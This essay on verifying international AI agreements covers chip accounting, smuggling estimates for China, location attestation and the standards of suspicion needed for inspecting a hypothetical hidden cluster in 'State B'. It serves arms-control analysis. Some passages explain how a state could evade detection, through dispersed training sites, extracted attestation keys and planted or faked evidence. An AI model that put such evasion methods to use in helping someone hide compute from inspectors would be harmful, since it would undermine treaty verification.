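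Splitting a cluster also reduces its performance, because chips in different buildings have to exchange data over much slower connections. Researchers have reduced this loss. Import AI (2025), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes an improved version of DiLoCo, a Google DeepMind method for training one model at separate sites. The improved version sends parts of the model in turn instead of all at once, which lowers the peak load on the connection, and it lets the chips keep working during the exchange. The company Prime Intellect had already used an open version of DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion parameters. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion, so this result did not show that the method works at the frontier. Traffic between sites is an additional sign of a hidden cluster that a single hall would not produce, but lower peaks make it harder to notice.

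The extra people needed to run a dispersed cluster may be a bigger problem for the cheating state. Every site needs a building, a power connection, guards and someone to repair the machines. Baker and colleagues therefore expect whistleblowers and interviews to keep working against dispersed clusters, even where satellites miss them. Their argument is strongest for the people who coordinate the training run and know about all the sites. A technician who looks after one small server room may not know that it is part of a larger cluster.

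## Counting chips, and what a gap in the count shows

A count of chips can show that hardware is missing before anyone suspects a particular building, whereas physical signs help inspectors guess what a particular building contains.

### The material balance

A material balance compares the chips a state should have with the chips it can account for:

unexplained remainder = (made + imported) − (declared + exported + failed or retired)

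In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher (the lead author of the MIRI draft treaty) and Lisa Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centers, but expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret sites. Covert data centers may be hard to detect, and advances in distributed training will let many small sites work as one. Chips are also closer to what an agreement is meant to regulate, and they come through a narrow supply chain. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Memory sales could therefore be used to check the number of chips a manufacturer reports.

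An account for State B might look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Entry | H100e |
|---|---|
| Made at home | 0 |
| Imported | 400,000 |
| Declared | 350,000 |
| Exported again | 10,000 |
| Failed or retired | 15,000 |
| **Unexplained remainder** | **25,000** |

The remainder is large enough to fill the suspected hall of 20,000 H100e, but its value as evidence depends on how accurate the other entries are.

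Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades. At a plant that processes plutonium as a liquid or powder, they compare the amount in the records with the amount they measure. The two never match exactly, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes. If a plant handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements were off by 1%, 80 kg could seem to disappear. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors therefore regard a gap as significant only if it is too large for measurement error to plausibly explain.

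Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects. Errors in the count come mostly from the records. Import papers may be false, an owner may not know how many chips have burnt out, and analysts may use the wrong rate to convert different models into H100 equivalents (H100e).

Suppose that State B's import figure has a standard error (a typical error) of 20,000 H100e, and the figure for failed chips has one of 10,000. If the errors are independent, they combine to

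√(20,000² + 10,000²) ≈ 22,400

With a common cut-off of three standard errors, only a gap above about 67,000 chips would be significant, so State B could hide three such halls. If exporters supplied a serial number for every chip, and inspectors saw the remains of scrapped ones, the two errors might fall to 4,000 and 2,000. The cut-off would then be about 13,400, and the same remainder of 25,000 would exceed it and need an explanation.

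State B's account would still miss smuggled chips. A smuggled chip never enters State B's import figures, so leaving it off the register creates no gap. The gap appears in the accounts of the country or company that officially received the chip and can no longer present it. Investigators looking for smuggled chips have to check accounts along the whole supply chain.

A rough version of the global account already exists. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a public count that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. According to the paper, researchers could probably trace much of the rest too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. The paper calls these units chips, but they are probably H100e, the unit in which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports almost the same total. The unaccounted-for million sets a rough upper limit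 on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but a million H100e would fill fifty halls like State B's, so the limit is far too high to be of much use.

### Estimating how many chips smugglers brought into China

Smuggling into China is the best-studied gap in the count. In April 2026, Epoch AI published a median estimate that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute. The estimate excludes chips outside China that Chinese companies rent.

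Nobody counted these chips. Epoch estimated the total in two ways, using simulations that draw each uncertain number at random many thousands of times.

One estimate starts with diversion, the point at which chips leave the legal supply chain. Epoch listed 12 cases from indictments and investigative reporting, involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that computing capacity. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware. The prosecutors state in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages suggest at least half of the total did. Epoch therefore assumes that between half and all of the hardware reached China. The other case involves Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company that BIS officers visited in 2025.

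Epoch then reduces the total for allegations that may be false or overstated, and increases it for undetected smuggling. At the median, it assumes that journalists and prosecutors have found 25% of all diverted compute. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). The main text gives a 90% range of 10–80%, but a footnote gives 10–60%.

That assumption accounts for most of the uncertainty. Suppose, for illustration, that the known cases account for 150,000 H100e smuggled into China. If they are a quarter of the total, smugglers brought in 600,000. If they are a tenth, the total is 1.5 million, and if they are 80%, it is under 190,000. Epoch's actual diversion estimate has nearly the same spread, with a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

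The other estimate starts with resale inside China, where sellers have to advertise and reporters can talk to them. For 2024, Epoch assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Epoch also assumes that around 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the figure to about 145,000. Through 2025, the full simulation gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

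Epoch averages random draws from the two estimates and gives the diversion estimate more weight. The combined median is still closer to the resale figure because both estimates include a small chance of very large totals, which raises the average. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is fully justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent, but the estimates rely on some of the same reporting.

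Two other groups have made similar estimates. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, made an estimate for 2025. The table shows the estimates in H100e, using Epoch's conversion of the CNAS figure.

| Source | Period | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
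|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates are fairly close, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and the CNAS model strongly influenced Epoch's resale estimate. ChinaTalk counts the 140,000 chips from 2024 as 140,000 H100e. Epoch's conversion is lower because CNAS assumed about a third of the chips were older, much weaker A100s.

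A single court case can shift these numbers considerably. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public, although no chips had moved in the meantime. The increase of 72,000 is more than three times the size of State B's hall.

Legal hardware is hard to count too. ChinaTalk estimates China's domestic production at the equivalent of 904,000 H100 chips, within a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. The range is wide partly because the performance of Huawei's chips is uncertain. ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burnt out.

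### Why a national gap cannot identify a building

The hall in State B is suspected of holding 20,000 H100e, about 3% of Epoch's median estimate for China. The 90% interval around that estimate is 1.31 million H100e wide, about 65 times the suspected 20,000. If State B's hidden stock were as uncertain as China's, inspectors could confiscate every chip in the hall and the estimate for the country would barely change.

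A national total also does not show how the chips are distributed. Smugglers' customers could be running 660,000 H100e in 33 halls of 20,000 each, or in several thousand server rooms. The total might make it more believable that State B has some undeclared clusters, but it does not indicate whether this building contains one.

A large national gap could justify stricter reporting or more routine visits throughout the country. To justify a challenge inspection of one building, the requesting state would need a record that connects missing chips to that address, or evidence from the site itself.

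### Missing chips at a single company

A gap at one company is much more informative, because a named owner can be asked to explain it. According to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites.

The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, more than a third of everything Megaspeed imported. Epoch assumes most of them are B200s and estimates their capacity at 111,000 H100e, over five times that of State B's hall. Counting errors of a few percent could not produce a gap this large. But the gap does not prove smuggling, and in Epoch's model the share of the missing chips that went to China could be anywhere from none to all.

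Several innocent explanations are possible, and investigators could test each of them.

| Possible explanation | What would test it |
|---|---|
| The chips were in storage or still on their way to a site | Shipping records and a visit to the warehouse |
| Megaspeed lawfully sold them or moved them abroad | Contracts, export papers and serial numbers at the new site |
| Nvidia's staff did not visit every site | Leases, electricity bills and a full list of sites |
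| The chips broke | Warranty claims, repair records and the broken parts |
| The two counts ended on different dates | A new count with the same end date |
| Import records counted some chips twice | Matching serial numbers shipment by shipment |

Breakage alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Even if every interruption in Meta's Llama 3 training run had destroyed a chip, which did not happen, the loss would have been about 17% a year. B200s had only begun to ship in quantity in 2025, so most of the missing GPUs would have been fairly new.

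Investigators also need to know who controls Megaspeed. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes the company's ownership as opaque and says its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Such ties would make diversion easier to arrange but not show where the chips are.

C4ADS also searched trade records for smaller movements. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth about $268,000, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total. But a shipment record can include a sender, a receiver and a delivery address, which no national estimate can provide.

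If a similar gap pointed to State B's hall, investigators would look for about 8,000 B200s, or a thousand eight-chip servers. They could ask Nvidia for the serial numbers of the missing chips, find the last company known to have held them, and trace its deliveries. A delivery traced to the hall's loading dock would be far stronger evidence than a national estimate. If the trail ended at a freight company in another country, investigators would still know whom to question next.

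### Confirming which chip is where

All these accounts depend on identifying individual chips. The simplest way is by serial number, which an inspector can compare with the manufacturer's sales list. But someone can move a label to another machine, and a replacement part may carry a new number. An operator could also show inspectors the same servers at two sites on different days. Inspectors can reduce this risk by visiting both sites at once, or by leaving seals and cameras behind.

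A chip can also carry a private key, a secret number stored in its circuits. To check the chip's identity, a verifier sends it a random message, and the chip signs the message with its key. The manufacturer's records show which chip the signature belongs to. This check, a form of attestation, is harder to fake than a printed label as long as nobody can copy the key.

The same exchange can limit where the chip might be. No signal travels faster than light, so the time a reply takes sets a maximum distance:

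maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a reply that arrives over fibre 4 milliseconds after the request must come from within 400 km of the server. Servers in several places can narrow the area further. A cheater can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel. A chip in Shanghai therefore could not pass for one in Singapore, about 3,800 km away, if a server in Singapore accepted only replies that arrived within a few milliseconds.

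A location check that can only place a chip within an area hundreds of kilometres across is still useful for export controls, which often depend on the country. Congress is considering a law that would require location checks. Such a check would do less to identify State B's hall, because an area that size contains many buildings. Scher and Thiergart see the lack of detail as a possible advantage, since operators may accept a check that reveals only a chip's general location.

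The method fails if someone extracts the private key. A small device in Singapore could then sign messages with the stolen key while the real chip worked in Shanghai. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls protecting this key the main security issue and says that chips probably need better protection against tampering before states can rely on location attestation.

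Recent hardware research supports this caution. In 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses physical access and inexpensive equipment to recover attestation keys from modern server processors. They attacked general-purpose processors, so the result does not show that anyone can extract the key from every AI chip. But a state hiding a cluster has unlimited physical access to the hardware and a far larger budget than a university laboratory.

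A chip in a hidden hall can also not respond. The verifier would then know that a chip had gone missing, but not where it was or whether it still worked. An agreement could require owners to explain every unresponsive chip within a fixed time and hand over the broken ones. That would improve the entry for failed chips in the material balance, which is otherwise one of the hardest to check.

The largest weakness in a chip count is the chips made before tracking began. Many have already changed hands, and they may lack the security features that location attestation needs. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that if states tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would need to search for hidden hardware only when an agreement began. That search would have to cover chips equivalent to more than 20 million H100s.

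Scher and Thiergart suggest attaching a secure second processor to existing chips, possibly inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They think one version could be ready in less than two years. This method would help with chips that owners bring in for the upgrade, so a state would first have to declare those chips.

### How much hidden hardware an agreement could tolerate

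No count will include every chip, so the parties to an agreement have to decide how large a hidden stock they can tolerate. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, presented as a recommendation rather than a prediction, allows for a hidden stock in its joint US-Chinese system for regulating AI. Its supplement on covert projects estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the scenario's text. Most chips are in data centers too large to hide, and customer records would lead to most of the others.

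The plan assumes that a cheating state secretly keeps the remaining 1.5%. In the scenario, its covert project has about 500,000 H100e, while the world has around 200 million at the start of 2029. The 1.5% is consistent with the 500,000 H100e if it is a share of one country's stock of about 33 million.

Tracing 98.5% is a demanding goal. A million unexplained H100e out of 20.2 million would be about 5%, more than three times the share the scenario allows. Governments with access to confidential sales records should be able to do better than public researchers, but nobody has shown that they can reach 98.5% when a state is hiding chips.

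State B's hall would hold only a twenty-fifth of the scenario's covert stock of 500,000 H100e. The scenario can tolerate that stock because the declared projects keep advancing with far more hardware. Astral Codex Ten reports the scenario's calculation that the covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But under the MIRI treaty, everyone else would have stopped advancing, so a small hidden cluster could matter much more. At half its peak speed, State B's hall could exceed that treaty's training limit in about 14 hours.

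## How strong a suspicion should be enough

Suppose the requesting state has three pieces of evidence about the hypothetical hall in State B. Satellite images of the cooling plant suggest a power demand of about 30 MW that no registered business explains. A local cloud company cannot account for some of the chips it imported. An informant says he has seen rows of AI servers in the building. This evidence does not prove a breach, and if it did, a visit would have little left to establish. An agreement has to specify how strong the evidence must be, short of proof, to justify a visit.

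An inspection can start from weaker evidence than a court needs for a judgment, because an inspection only gathers facts, while a judgment decides who is at fault. International tribunals have traditionally required either proof beyond reasonable doubt or a preponderance of evidence, which means that a claim is more likely true than false. Existing treaties use very different words to describe the suspicion needed for an inspection.

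### What existing rules demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* sets no minimum standard of evidence. A state that requests a challenge inspection must provide all appropriate information behind its concern and refrain from "unfounded" requests. The OPCW's council can stop a request that it considers "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the Convention. After the visit, the council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right and, if it did, whether it should bear some of the cost. These rules exclude the worst requests, but governments could still disagree about whether a single satellite photograph is enough to support a request.

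The IAEA can ask for a special inspection if it considers the information from a state "not adequate" to fulfil its responsibilities. That information includes the state's explanations and the results of routine visits. A gap in the agency's knowledge is therefore enough, even if nobody suspects that anything is hidden in a particular building. In 1993 the IAEA asked to see two undeclared sites in North Korea because it wanted samples of waste that could show whether the country had secretly reprocessed nuclear fuel. It did not expect to find hidden nuclear material there. Under a similar rule for AI, inspectors could ask to see a scrapyard to check how many chips had really failed.

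The IAEA has been slow to use its power to request special inspections. Heinonen (2010) wrote in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* that the agency was reluctant to do so even when the circumstances clearly warranted it, as in Syria. Part of the reason is probably that requesting one shows publicly that the agency does not accept a government's account.

States that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a supplement to the basic safeguards agreement, are subject to a lighter procedure called complementary access. According to PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, training material from a US national laboratory, the agency may not check a state's information "mechanistically or systematically", but it may visit certain locations "on a selective basis" to make sure that they contain no undeclared material. It needs no suspicion for these visits. To visit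 other types of location, it needs a question about whether the state's declaration is correct and complete, as the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains.

The lower bar matters in practice. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that inspectors investigate suspect sites much more often under Additional Protocols, where the political obstacles are much smaller. He found no known major failure of safeguards in states with a Protocol, although at most a few known attempts at serious cheating have tested those safeguards. The older safeguards focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

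The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, which has not entered into force, restricts the kind of evidence that can support an inspection request. Under the text in Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), a request must rest on data from the treaty's sensor network, technical information from a state's national technical means, or both. A detailed confession apparently could not support a request on its own, even though a faint tremor could. A state that makes a frivolous or abusive request may have to pay for the preparations and may temporarily lose its right to request inspections.

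A US commentary on the treaty, *Article IV*, records that some negotiating states opposed even the use of data from national technical means as grounds for a request. The United States and several others argued that the data was appropriate and valuable, and all delegations eventually agreed. The treaty's rule would be too narrow for AI hardware, because there is no worldwide sensor network for detecting data centers and some of the best evidence comes from employees and delivery records.

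The law of the sea offers a short and well-known formula. Warships may not normally board foreign ships on the high seas, but Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes an exception if there is "reasonable ground for suspecting" one of five things:

- piracy
- the slave trade
- unauthorised broadcasting
- that the ship has no nationality
- that the ship really has the same nationality as the warship, despite flying another flag or none

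Article 110 gives no right to visit a ship suspected of something not on its list, however strong the suspicion. Drug trafficking is not on the list, and European judges rejected France's attempt to rely on the article after its navy pursued the *Winner*, a ship suspected of carrying drugs.

An officer visiting the ship first checks its right to fly its flag. If suspicion remains after he has seen the documents, he may examine the ship further, but must do so "with all possible consideration". If the suspicion proves unfounded, the ship is entitled to compensation for any loss or damage, provided it did nothing to justify the suspicion. Under the same rule in an AI agreement, State B would receive compensation for lost computing time if the hall turned out to contain web servers, but not if State B had disguised the hall as a warehouse. The convention does not define reasonable grounds for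 suspicion, but the duty to compensate for mistakes gives a captain a motive to be careful.

Article X of MIRI's draft treaty allows a challenge inspection "upon credible information about dangerous AI activities". The draft does not define "credible", which could refer to the reliability of a source, the probability of a breach, or both. "Dangerous AI activities" is also unclear. The article's section on whistleblowers mentions concealed chips and undeclared data centers, but its section on inspections does not. State B could therefore argue that keeping a hall full of unregistered but idle chips breaks the registration rules but is not a dangerous activity.

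If each rule applied to data centers, the same evidence about State B's hall would get different answers.

| Rule | Would the evidence be enough for a visit? |
|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Probably, because the request has some foundation |
| IAEA special inspection | Only if State B's reports and explanations left the matter open |
| IAEA complementary access | Probably, as a question about whether State B's register is complete |
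| Test-ban treaty | The satellite images could support a request, but the informant and the company's records could not do so alone |
| Law of the sea | Probably, but a false alarm could mean compensation |
| MIRI's draft | It depends on the meaning of "credible" and "dangerous" |

### Turning suspicion into a probability

Two governments could both accept the words "reasonable ground" while one had a 5% chance of a breach in mind and the other 60%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can at least show where they disagree:

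posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The prior odds are the odds that a site is in breach before anyone considers the evidence about it. They express the base rate, the share of comparable sites in breach. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the site is in breach than if it is not. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, the odds after considering the evidence.

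The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 2% of halls like State B's are in breach. If 80% of guilty halls but only 10% of innocent ones would show such an unexplained demand for power, the likelihood ratio for that evidence is 8. The ratio for the company's missing chips is only 2, because they could be anywhere. The ratio for the informant's report is 5, because people with a grudge or hoping for a reward also report innocent buildings.

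| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a breach | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Unexplained power | 8 | 8 to 49 | 14% |
| Chip gap at the company | 2 | 16 to 49 | 25% |
| Informant | 5 | 80 to 49 | 62% |

The table leaves out the gap in State B's national chip count. That gap is almost no evidence about any single building, so its ratio is close to 1.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each piece of evidence adds information that the others do not contain. Suppose the informant never entered the hall and based his report only on the satellite images. His report would then be about equally likely whether or not there was a breach, because the images exist in either case. Its ratio would fall to about 1, and the probability would stay at 25%. A case file with three reports may therefore contain only two pieces of evidence, and an analyst who counts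 all three will more than double the apparent probability of a breach.

### How probable a breach should be

Whether 25% or 62% is enough depends on the harm that each possible mistake would do. Let *C* be the cost of a needless visit, which includes lost computing time, exposed secrets and the insult of a false accusation. Let *L* be the loss from a missed breach, which includes whatever State B could do with the cluster before anyone found it. If *p* is the probability of a breach, a visit has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and staying away has an expected cost of p × L. The visit is worthwhile if p × L is larger, which means that

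p > C / (C + L)

If a missed breach would be nine times as harmful as a needless visit, an inspection is justified when the probability of a breach exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Both results for State B's hall exceed that threshold. At 25%, the hall is three times as likely to be legitimate as illicit, but inspectors should still go, for the same reason that fire brigades answer alarms that are probably false.

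Governments that adopt a bar of 10% have to accept in advance that many inspections will be fruitless. At sites with a 25% chance of guilt, about three visits in four would find nothing. That many false alarms could strain the agreement, as Coe and Vaynman warned. If voters and generals see each inspection of an innocent hall as a provocation, *C* is larger than it looked and the bar should be higher.

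The formula also assumes that a visit to a guilty site always succeeds. If inspectors would find the cluster only with probability *d*, because the state could move or disguise it, a visit saves d × L on average and the bar becomes C / (C + d × L). If *d* is one half, the bar rises from 10% to about 18%. Inspections that often fail need stronger suspicion because they burden the inspected state just as much but benefit everyone else less. Faster and more thorough inspections would therefore need less evidence to justify them.

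Reducing *C* has a similar effect. A visit that only counts chips exposes less than one that examines workloads, so it needs less suspicion. An AI agreement could also remove the accusation by allowing selective visits without any suspicion, as the Additional Protocol does at some locations. A visit would then imply much less about the host.

### Why a good detector can mostly flag innocent buildings

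Suspicions will often begin with a search instead of a tip. Suppose that analysts run satellite images of 500 large buildings through a classifier, and that exactly one of the buildings hides a cluster. The classifier flags 90% of guilty buildings and 5% of innocent ones, which sounds accurate. On average it would flag 0.9 guilty buildings and 499 × 0.05, or about 25, innocent ones. Among some 26 flagged buildings, the chance that any given one is guilty is

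0.9 / 25.85 ≈ 3.5%

Here, "90% accurate" means that a building in breach has a 90% chance of being flagged. A government may misread it as the chance that a flagged building is in breach, which is what the decision depends on. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 90/5 = 18, more than twice that of the unexplained power in State B. But because the odds of a breach started at 1 to 499, a flag raises the probability to only about 3.5%, which is below the 10% bar.

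A classifier with fewer false alarms would make each flagged building more likely to be the real cluster, but the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.6% for that chance to reach 10%. Analysts could also examine the 26 flagged buildings again with a different method. If that method were as accurate as the classifier and its errors were unrelated to the classifier's, about two buildings would remain, each with a 39% chance of being the real cluster. However, the chance of missing the real cluster would rise from 10% to 19%.

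A search for large clusters would cover about 500 buildings, going by the counts in *How to Catch a GPU*. A search for smaller clusters would cover tens of thousands of sites, and a false alarm rate of 5% would wrongly flag thousands of them. Clymer's satellite classifier has no published false alarm rate, so nobody can yet say how much suspicion a flag from it justifies.

### Disagreements about the starting point

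The 2% base rate in State B's case is an assumption with no evidence behind it, and real governments would argue about it. State B would say that it keeps its promises, while the requesting state would say that State B has cheated before.

As a rough comparison, the IAEA's governing board took action over undeclared material or incomplete declarations in at least four states between 1991 and 2003: Iraq, Romania, North Korea and Iran. By Baker's count, all but ten states have promised in nonproliferation treaties not to acquire nuclear weapons, so these four are about 2% of them. That figure includes only known cases. It is also a rate per country, and the rate per building would be much lower, because a cheating country has many buildings and may hide a cluster in only one.

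The table shows how much the prior changes the result for State B's hall. The lowest prior is the rate in the search of 500 buildings, and the highest might reflect a country with a record of cheating.

| Prior | With an independent informant | If the informant repeats the images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (1 in 500) | 14% | 3% |
| 2% | 62% | 25% |
| 10% | 90% | 64% |

With an independent informant, the probability that the hall is in breach exceeds the 10% bar under all three priors, so the two governments have no practical need to settle their argument over the prior. Without the informant, the decision depends on whether the prior is above or below about 0.7%, so they can narrow the argument to whether more or fewer than 1 in 145 such halls are in breach.

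The starting rate also depends on how a building attracted attention. If analysts noticed State B's hall only because they were searching hundreds of sites for unexplained power, they should start with the rate for all those sites. If they started with a higher rate for "suspicious halls" and then multiplied by 8 for the power, they would count the same evidence twice.

### Planted evidence and invented precision

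A government could plant evidence to get a look inside a rival's best laboratory, and the calculation can allow for this. Suppose an informant would come forward with a probability of 25% if there was a breach at the hall and 5% if there was not, a ratio of 5. If there is also a 10% chance that somebody would plant such a report whether or not there was a breach, the two probabilities become 32.5% and 14.5%, and the ratio falls to about 2.2. The probability of a breach, given the report, then drops from 62% to 42%.

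The suspected state can also fake evidence of innocence, for example by installing a few rows of cryptocurrency machines near the door or preparing false contracts. In 1991 the head of the IAEA told its board that outsiders might offer information for ulterior motives and that relying on it uncritically would be a mistake, but that refusing all outside information would be a worse one. Evidence should carry more weight than a single document if many people would have had to cooperate to fake it, as with matching records from a supplier, a shipper and a customs office in different countries.

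False precision is a danger even if everybody is honest. No one has measured how often halls with and without illicit compute show unexplained power use, and an expert who puts the ratio at 8 could as easily have put it at 4 or 16. If all three ratios in State B's case were half as large, the probability would be 17%, and if all were twice as large, it would be 93%. Instead of reporting 62%, it would be more honest to say that the probability is between one in six and nine in ten, and that the whole range is above the bar.

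Analysts can also adjust the ratios until they get the answer their government wants. Writing down the ratio for each kind of evidence before a case arises would limit this, as would asking several experts to estimate it separately. Later inspections would show whether the estimates had been too high or too low, but with a handful of visits a year, this would be slow.

### Who decides what a mistake costs

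The probability of a breach needed to justify an inspection depends entirely on the ratio of *L*, the harm from a missed breach, to *C*, the harm from a needless visit. The requesting state has reason to exaggerate this ratio because it does not suffer the disruption of a needless visit, while the inspected state has reason to understate it because it is not threatened by its own hidden cluster. If the inspected state insisted that a needless visit was as bad as a missed breach, the required probability would be 50%. If the requesting state claimed that a missed breach was 99 times worse, it would be 1%.

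The ratio also depends on the purpose of the agreement. The suspected hall could exceed the MIRI treaty's training limit in less than a day, and Scher and colleagues regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable. Anyone who shares that view will set *L* thousands of times higher than *C*. In an agreement that only registers clusters and lets everyone keep building, 20,000 unregistered H100e might change little, and *L* could be modest.

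If *L* is more than 49 times *C*, the bar falls below 2%, which was the base rate for halls like State B's before any evidence. Every comparable hall would then qualify for a visit, so the standard of suspicion would no longer distinguish between them. An agreement with stakes that high should provide for routine or random visits to large buildings instead of treating each visit as a response to a particular suspicion.

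Compensation on the model of the law of the sea would correct part of the bias, because a requesting state that had to pay for a needless visit would bear some of *C* itself and have less reason to ignore it. But payment would not undo the exposure of a secret, and a rich government might be willing to pay for a look inside. The parties would do better to agree on a ratio when they negotiate the treaty, before either knows which of them will make the first request. Even then, a state that expects to receive most of the visits would argue for a high standard of suspicion.

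### Why the treaty should use words

The calculation is useful for preparing and checking a decision, but a percentage would work badly as a legal standard. No outsider could verify whether a government's true estimate was 12% or 8%, and a government that wanted an inspection would report a number above the threshold. The other state would need to see the underlying intelligence to challenge that number. A standard expressed in words would also be easier to apply to kinds of evidence that the drafters did not foresee.

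States have long experience of applying phrases such as "reasonable ground" at sea. The weakness of such a phrase is that everyone can read their own bar into it, which is also what is wrong with "credible information". The remedy is to make the words more specific. An AI agreement could require

*specific information, from at least two independent sources, that gives reasonable ground for suspecting an undeclared cluster above the registration threshold at an identified site.*

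"Specific" and "identified site" would rule out a request based only on a national chip gap. "Independent" would rule out an informant who only repeats what the satellite images show. Naming the undeclared cluster would close the loophole in MIRI's draft, because State B could no longer argue that idle chips are harmless. The clause would not settle what is reasonable, but the parties could attach worked examples, as tax authorities do to explain vague rules. The examples could show that State B's case with an independent informant is enough and that a single flag from a satellite search is not.

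A drawback of requiring two sources is that one exceptional source can be stronger than three ordinary ones. An example is an engineer who leaves State B with photographs of servers and their serial numbers. If the numbers match chips unaccounted for in the manufacturer's records, the manufacturer counts as a second source and the requirement is met. A story is a poor basis for a visit if nobody can check any of its details, however alarming it sounds.

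### Asking first, checking remotely, then visiting

With a single standard of suspicion, the only options are a full inspection or nothing. Less intrusive steps need less evidence, and most treaties already include such steps. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must answer another party's request for clarification within ten days. The test-ban treaty gives a state 48 hours to answer such a request. Once a party has requested an inspection, the state has 72 hours to answer questions from the head of the treaty's organisation. During an inspection, the treaty's inspectors should begin with the least intrusive procedures wherever possible, according to the text published by the Centre for International Law.

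The formula that weighs missed breaches against needless visits can also suggest a threshold of suspicion for each step. This example again treats a missed breach as nine times as bad as a needless visit. If a needless question is a fiftieth as bad as a needless visit, and asking would expose one breach in ten, the threshold for asking is about 2%. If a needless remote check is a fifth as bad as a needless visit, and remote checks would expose half of all breaches, the threshold for a check is about 4%. The threshold for a visit stays at 10%, assuming a visit always exposes any breach that exists. These figures are illustrative, but the order would be the same for any plausible numbers.

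| Step | Evidence it needs | What State B has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Question | One specific sign at an identified site, such as a flag from a satellite search | Explain what the building is for and provide records |
| Remote check | A sign that the answer does not explain, or a second sign | Release electricity data, allow sensors outside the fence, or have chips confirm their location electronically |
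| Visit | Two independent sources and no convincing explanation | Admit inspectors |

This arrangement works well for the search of 500 buildings. Each flagged building has a 3.5% chance of containing illicit compute, which is enough to justify asking a question but not running a remote check. Sending letters about all 26 flagged buildings would be a small burden, but visiting them all would wreck most agreements.

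A convincing reply from the suspected state can lower the probability enough to close a case. Suppose State B replies that the hall is a cryptocurrency mine and supplies contracts, tax records and proof of payments from mining. If State B were ten times as likely to produce such papers for an innocent hall as for a guilty one, the likelihood ratio would be 0.1. With the informant who only repeated the images, the probability would fall from 25% to 3%, and the case could be closed. With an independent informant, it would fall from 62% to 14%, which is still above the threshold for a visit. A remote check might resolve the remaining suspicion. For example, if the cloud company's missing chips responded to a signed request from a declared data center, that part of the suspicion would disappear. A refusal to answer is also evidence, but its weight depends on how likely an innocent state would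 be to refuse.

Baker's history of nuclear inspections gives a practical reason to begin with the lower steps. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and he recommends building an incomplete system for AI that states can quickly complete once they have the political will. The United States and China could agree to answer each other's questions about particular buildings long before either would let the other inspect one. They would also learn how often a legitimate site looks suspicious, a figure missing from every calculation here.

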